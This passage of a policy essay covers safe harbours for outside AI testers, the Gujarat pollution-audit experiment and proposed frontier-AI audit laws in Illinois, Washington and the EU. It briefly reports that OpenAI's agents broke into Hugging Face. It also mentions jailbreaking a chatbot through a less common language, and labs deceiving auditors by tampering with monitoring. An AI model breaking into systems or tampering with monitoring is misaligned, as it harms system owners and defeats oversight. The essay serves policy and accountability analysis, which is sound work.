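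The groups called the subpoenas intimidation. They reported that insurers had refused to cover them and that the legal work had slowed them down. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. Even a group with nothing to hide has to search its messages and probably pay a lawyer, which is a heavy burden for an organisation with one employee. Employees of AI companies may also stop talking to an evaluator if they think their employer could later demand the messages.

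### A promise not to punish testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue them for breaking its terms, the anti-hacking law or section 1201. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake.

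In return, testers would avoid harming users or taking private data. They would report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or independent reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension, so that the company would not be the only judge of whether a tester had acted in good faith.

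Under the paper's proposal, legal protection would depend on what people did, so criminals who claimed to be researchers would lose it if they broke the rules. This works well for lawsuits, which happen after the person has acted, but less well for account suspensions, because an automated system has to decide whether to block a user before anyone knows what that user will do with the answer.

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI broadened its existing safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it did not make clear exactly what these covered. This is good evidence that the proposal influenced at least one developer. But a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer had comprehensive protections for outside evaluators.

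Many companies also pay people to report security flaws, but in 2024 their schemes mostly covered traditional problems such as breaking into another user's account, and did not easily accommodate reports of, for example, a chatbot encouraging self-harm. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs such schemes for other companies, published a standard promise that organisations can adopt to protect good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to protect people who study unintended behaviour and outputs as well as conventional security flaws. It protects testers only if the company whose model they are testing adopts it.

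The US government has done less to protect AI testers than security researchers. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for "good-faith security research", but testing whether a chatbot is biased or gives dangerous medical advice may not count. Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias and other faults in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, after concluding that section 1201 was not the main obstacle to their work. That conclusion suggests section 1201 is less of a threat, but the Office had no power over the terms of service and account bans that worried researchers more.

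In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, written for federal policymakers, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. The protections testers have gained so far are policies and voluntary promises, not statutes, so a company or a new administration can withdraw them.

### When the proof is itself dangerous

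The proposal is hardest to apply when a tester has to obtain something harmful to prove a flaw exists. Suppose a biologist suspects that a chatbot refuses to explain in English how to make a dangerous virus more contagious, but will explain it in a less widely spoken language. A vague answer would prove little, so she keeps asking until the chatbot gives detailed instructions. The developer can't distinguish her conversation from a terrorist's.

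If an evaluator has no safe harbour, the developer may close her account before she finishes testing, and her report would be an admission that she had broken its terms. A safe harbour would let her tell the developer what she had found, keep the instructions secret, publish the general flaw after 90 days and appeal against any suspension.

But a terrorist could follow the same rules, report the flaw and keep a copy of the instructions. When the knowledge itself is dangerous, judging people by their later conduct comes too late. For the most dangerous subjects, advance approval by a university or another trusted body is therefore better than an appeal afterwards. The biologist could also start with a request that the chatbot should refuse but that has a harmless answer. If the chatbot answers it, the developer or a government institute could repeat the test with the real question.

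In some countries it is a crime to knowingly make a model produce certain images, even to test its safeguards. A developer's promise not to sue does not protect testers from prosecution, and only governments can offer that protection. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours for this kind of testing.

### Known bans and unknown silences

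There seems to be no public example of a frontier developer suing someone just for testing its model. Account bans are better documented. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney did so the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' identities, so outsiders cannot check whether each ban was unfair.

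The paper does describe one case, involving its co-author Reid Southen, an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard for him to start again.

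Nobody can calculate a ban rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many people test models in ways that break the terms. Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, so the rate there may have been low. Even if few testers are banned, the threat of a ban could deter many others. Suppose 100 researchers consider testing a model for a dangerous flaw and 60 give up for fear of losing accounts they need for other work. If the developer bans two of the 40 who go ahead, it has banned only 5% of testers, but its rules have prevented more than half of the research.

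No one knows how many researchers gave up on testing. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this left out researchers who had decided not to test. Those who did test said that many researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tried something. They also said that some had an incentive to study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones, or to share serious findings only with close contacts.

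A survey of researchers could show which projects they had dropped and why, but it would have to reach people who never published anything on the subject. Developers could also publish how many suspended users said they were doing research, and how many of those users got their accounts back.

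## Mandatory audits, and who picks and pays the auditor

A safe harbour would stop companies from punishing people who test AI models, but it would not make the companies open their records. A law requiring audits could do that, though it also raises the problem of who chooses and pays the auditor. In most industries the audited company does both, and the best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

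### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. At first, each plant hired its own audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

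*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities for a new system, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

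The colleges also checked a sample of those 240 plants. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal, when the true share was about 56%. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, about one in three of the readings they reported as legal was false.

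The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false clean reading, though by the same measure about one clean reading in twelve was still false. Better incentives changed how individual firms behaved, since some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them.

The plants with assigned auditors then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, almost entirely through cleaner waste water. The improvement in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% for air and water pollutants.

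The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance. How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was only slightly over, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to fear an honest report.

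The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits helped most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Two years was too short to find out whether auditors and the colleges checking them would eventually collude. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year under either system.

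Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. J-PAL reports that the plants pay a fixed price. Company funding appears to be less of a problem when the company can't choose the auditor or set the fee.

### What Illinois will require

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, when its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with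 the Act's rules on frameworks and related disclosures.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. But no state body approves auditors, and a developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different one the following year. These rules are weaker than those of Gujarat's old system, which required auditors to be certified and limited their terms to three years, yet still produced widespread false readings.

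The auditor gets much better access than most evaluators. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any serious departures, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, name the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest they have.

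Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general and emergency-management agency also receive the redacted copy. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report.

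A serious weakness of the Illinois law is that a developer could tell the attorney general no more than it tells the public, and published reports can omit important evidence. In November, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version of METR's assessment. The law requires the developer to keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. A prosecutor could presumably demand the report during a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to sue.

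A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and the Act sets none for an auditor who signs a careless report. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the best-known developers it is a far smaller share. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, could cut off a plant's electricity, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

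California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). A developer could comply by describing a brief test by a friendly consultant. Both laws set the same maximum penalty as Illinois for a first violation, and New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

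MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the approach these three states share as the basis for a national standard. Even without a national standard, the audits may have national effects, because a customer in Texas can read a report published under Illinois law.

### Licensed auditors

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would fix one of the main gaps in the Illinois law. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and large developers would have to hire one of them.

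These auditors would examine each developer twice a year, and again whenever CAISI's director asked. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that they would send reports to the director and judge whether a company had complied with the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. A developer could therefore fail because its framework was weak, even if it had followed it perfectly. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A large developer would fear an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop, more than a $1 million fine.

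An auditor that could lose its licence has a reason to satisfy the regulator as well as its client, but Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates too. The developer would still hire the auditor, and auditors would still compete for its business.

The table compares the four systems. The Gujarat columns describe the arrangements before and during the experiment.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois law | Federal draft |
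|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves auditors | Regulator | Regulator | Nobody | CAISI |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw | The developer | The developer, from those licensed |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Regulator, in theory | Colleges, by repeating a fifth of readings | Nobody | CAISI |
| What the regulator receives | Full report | Full report | Redacted report | Report after each audit |

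The federal draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Some conservatives oppose overriding the states, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called it a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Illinois' Act lets the state accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if the federal rules include audits at least as strict.

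Members of Congress proposed more bills after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but no federal audit requirement had become law by early December. Before the federal draft, SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed similar licensed auditors and offered the developers they certified some protection from lawsuits, but it did not pass that year. Virginia has ordered officials to study whether such a system would work.

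The European Union relies on outside testing rather than audits. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to let qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models for severe risks. They can skip this outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

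Under the European code, the developer chooses the evaluator and reports to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. The fines are much larger than in Illinois. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. But an outside evaluation of a model doesn't establish whether the company follows its own safety rules, which is the main question in an Illinois audit.

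### How deep an audit should go

The Illinois law doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be. AVERI, the nonprofit that works on audit standards, addressed this in January 2026 with the four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For each level, the table gives an example of what an auditor could find and what they would probably miss. The costs are very uncertain estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

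| Level | Time and cost | Could find | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | A model that writes working code for cyberattacks | A company that doesn't follow its written policies |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | A company that reports only its favourable test results | A secret training run |
| 3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | A large secret training run | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring system |
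| 4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | A small secret training run, or a hidden copy of a model without safeguards | A method of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor tests one system and largely takes the company's word for the rest. At level 2, it repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At level 3, it can examine any part of the company and watches major decisions as the company makes them.

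Level 4 assumes the company may be lying. It involves surprise inspections, records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and several audit teams that work separately. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need this level to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

Audi's false assurance to California regulators would probably have survived a level 1 audit, because level 1 auditors accept most statements from the company. It might also have survived a level 2 audit, because level 2 auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might be possible in 2027 if people invested enough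 in the necessary technology.

These recommendations are realistic about what auditors can do, but the rules on payment are less convincing. The money must come from somebody other than the audited company only at level 3 and above. At level 2, auditors must avoid depending on one client for too much of their revenue, and people must wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. At level 1, auditors mainly have to disclose their conflicts of interest. But the less evidence an auditor sees, the easier it is to give the client the benefit of the doubt. Gujarat's auditors wrote their false reports after cheap, shallow audits. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and it would make sense to start with the lower levels, where most early audits will be.

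Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could get more work if audits became common. This conflict of interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and not every co-author endorses all of it. But lawmakers deciding how many audits to require, and how expensive they should be, should also consult people who won't be doing the audits.

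A level 2 audit costs an estimated $1 million, which is about the same as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation. A developer might therefore save money by skipping its first audit. Most would probably hire an auditor anyway to avoid embarrassment, but they would have little financial reason to choose a thorough one.

### Would the auditors stay honest?

AI auditors may be harder to corrupt than Gujarat's, because only a few organisations can audit a frontier developer and their reputations are valuable. Gujarat had dozens of obscure audit firms competing on price. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, and found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

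But reputation hasn't always been enough in wealthier, more concentrated industries. Duflo and colleagues describe a study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. An AI auditor with four possible clients would be in a similar position, since losing one could cost it a quarter of its income.

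Illinois could adopt most of Gujarat's solution without creating a new tax. Its Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. The state could collect audit fees in the same way, set the price and assign the auditors. If audits of ten developers cost $1 million each, and a second team repeated part of the work at two of them for $500,000 each, the total would be $11 million, or $1.1 million per developer.

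Assigning a new auditor every year would waste time, because it takes months to understand how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. Developers would also object to showing their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. That is a fair concern if the auditor also advises a competitor, so the state should let developers object to an auditor for specific reasons, but not because the auditor is known to be strict.

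Someone must also check the auditors. After the accounting scandals around Enron, Congress created an oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI, with the government approving its standards. The federal draft would give much of this job to CAISI, while Illinois has not assigned it to anyone.

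### Vague rules and few experts

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but none exist yet for frontier AI. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a company took enough care over a danger that has never materialised, whereas a pollution auditor can compare a reading with a legal limit.

Illinois partly avoids this difficulty by checking companies against their own frameworks. If a developer promises that outsiders will test every new model for at least two weeks before release, an auditor can check the dates and fail the developer if it allowed only ten days. But a developer that promises outside testing "where appropriate" is almost impossible to fail. A law that punishes broken promises but not vague ones therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Before such penalties existed, four leading developers had already weakened their pledges to pause.

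The Act limits this tactic a little. A framework must cover ten subjects, including risks from models that a company uses only internally, and a company that significantly changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. A regulator that set minimum standards would limit the tactic more. The federal draft would let the Secretary of Commerce set such standards.

The law firm Cooley (2026) says the Illinois law may begin a new phase of regulation, in which companies must document their safety processes and also show that they work as intended. Whether the audits achieve that will depend largely on what evidence auditors accept. A signed form may confirm that a safety review took place, but an auditor would have to interview the reviewers to find out whether their manager ignored them.

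There may also be too few people who can do this work well. Even METR is a small organisation, and a level 2 audit takes several months. The Illinois law doesn't require an auditor to have its own AI experts, only experience of employing or contracting with them, so a large accounting firm could win the contracts and hire a few specialists when it needed them. That may be sensible, because accountants know how to examine a company's internal controls and AI researchers generally don't. But if the specialists only test the model while the accountants write the conclusions, a serious technical problem could get only a vague sentence deep in the report.

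Brundage and colleagues also favour audits by teams from several organisations, with one lead auditor taking responsibility. They hope automation will eventually reduce the cost. Waiting until enough experts exist would be risky, because few people will train for a job that no law requires. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, which is a reasonable compromise, although models will have changed a lot by then.

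### What a pass would mean

A clean audit could make the public too confident. In Illinois, it would mean only that a company had substantially followed its own framework and the Act's other disclosure rules over the past year. The framework might be poor, or the company might have released a much more capable model since the audit.

An auditor can also assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that finds a company's best-known product well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere. This is an easy mistake because the public product usually has the most documents and the strongest safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

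Auditors could reduce this risk by stating on the first page their assurance level, what they did not examine, and what would make their conclusion out of date. Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, an audit of a chatbot could lapse if the developer let it send emails or gave it access to users' files. Companies that want to advertise a pass for a full year might resist this, which is a good reason to write it into the rules.

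If a company refuses to provide evidence, the auditor should normally draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, the report will be full of polite references to missing evidence, which most customers won't read. An Illinois report could make non-compliance as clear as a bad crash-test rating, but only if the auditor plainly states that the developer didn't comply.

### Work that would remain for unpaid evaluators

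Mandatory audits would leave many harms uncovered. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition would exclude a chatbot that gave dangerous advice about warfarin to thousands of people, one at a time, or one that encouraged individual teenagers to harm themselves. Groups such as Common Sense Media would still have to find these problems, and they could do so without an auditor's access.

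Outside evaluators could also act as unofficial back-checkers, at least for publicly released models, by comparing an auditor's findings with their own tests. A large difference would give the attorney general a specific question to ask, though it wouldn't prove that the auditor was dishonest, because the model may have changed.

Evaluators who have no AI companies as clients could watch the auditors too. Illinois audit reports must name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. After a few years, a small nonprofit could list which auditors had never found a serious violation, which developers had changed auditors after a bad report, and which reports had the most text redacted. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund research on audit quality. Philanthropists would be the best funders, for the same reason that developers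 shouldn't choose their own auditors.

Some of today's unpaid evaluators may become auditors. METR has the expertise, but it has never accepted money from AI companies and would have to give up that rule to take a developer-funded contract. A central fund would let it audit developers without depending on them for income. Until one exists, METR might be more useful outside the paid system, reviewing other auditors' work as it has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. But developers could respond by withdrawing the access they now give voluntarily, on the grounds that they already have an auditor.

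Outsiders will have little legal power under the Illinois law. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but officials are required to review only the developers' reports. Campaign groups cannot use the Act to sue a developer that breaks it. The Act protects a developer's safety staff if they report a serious danger, but it doesn't protect outside testers who do the same.
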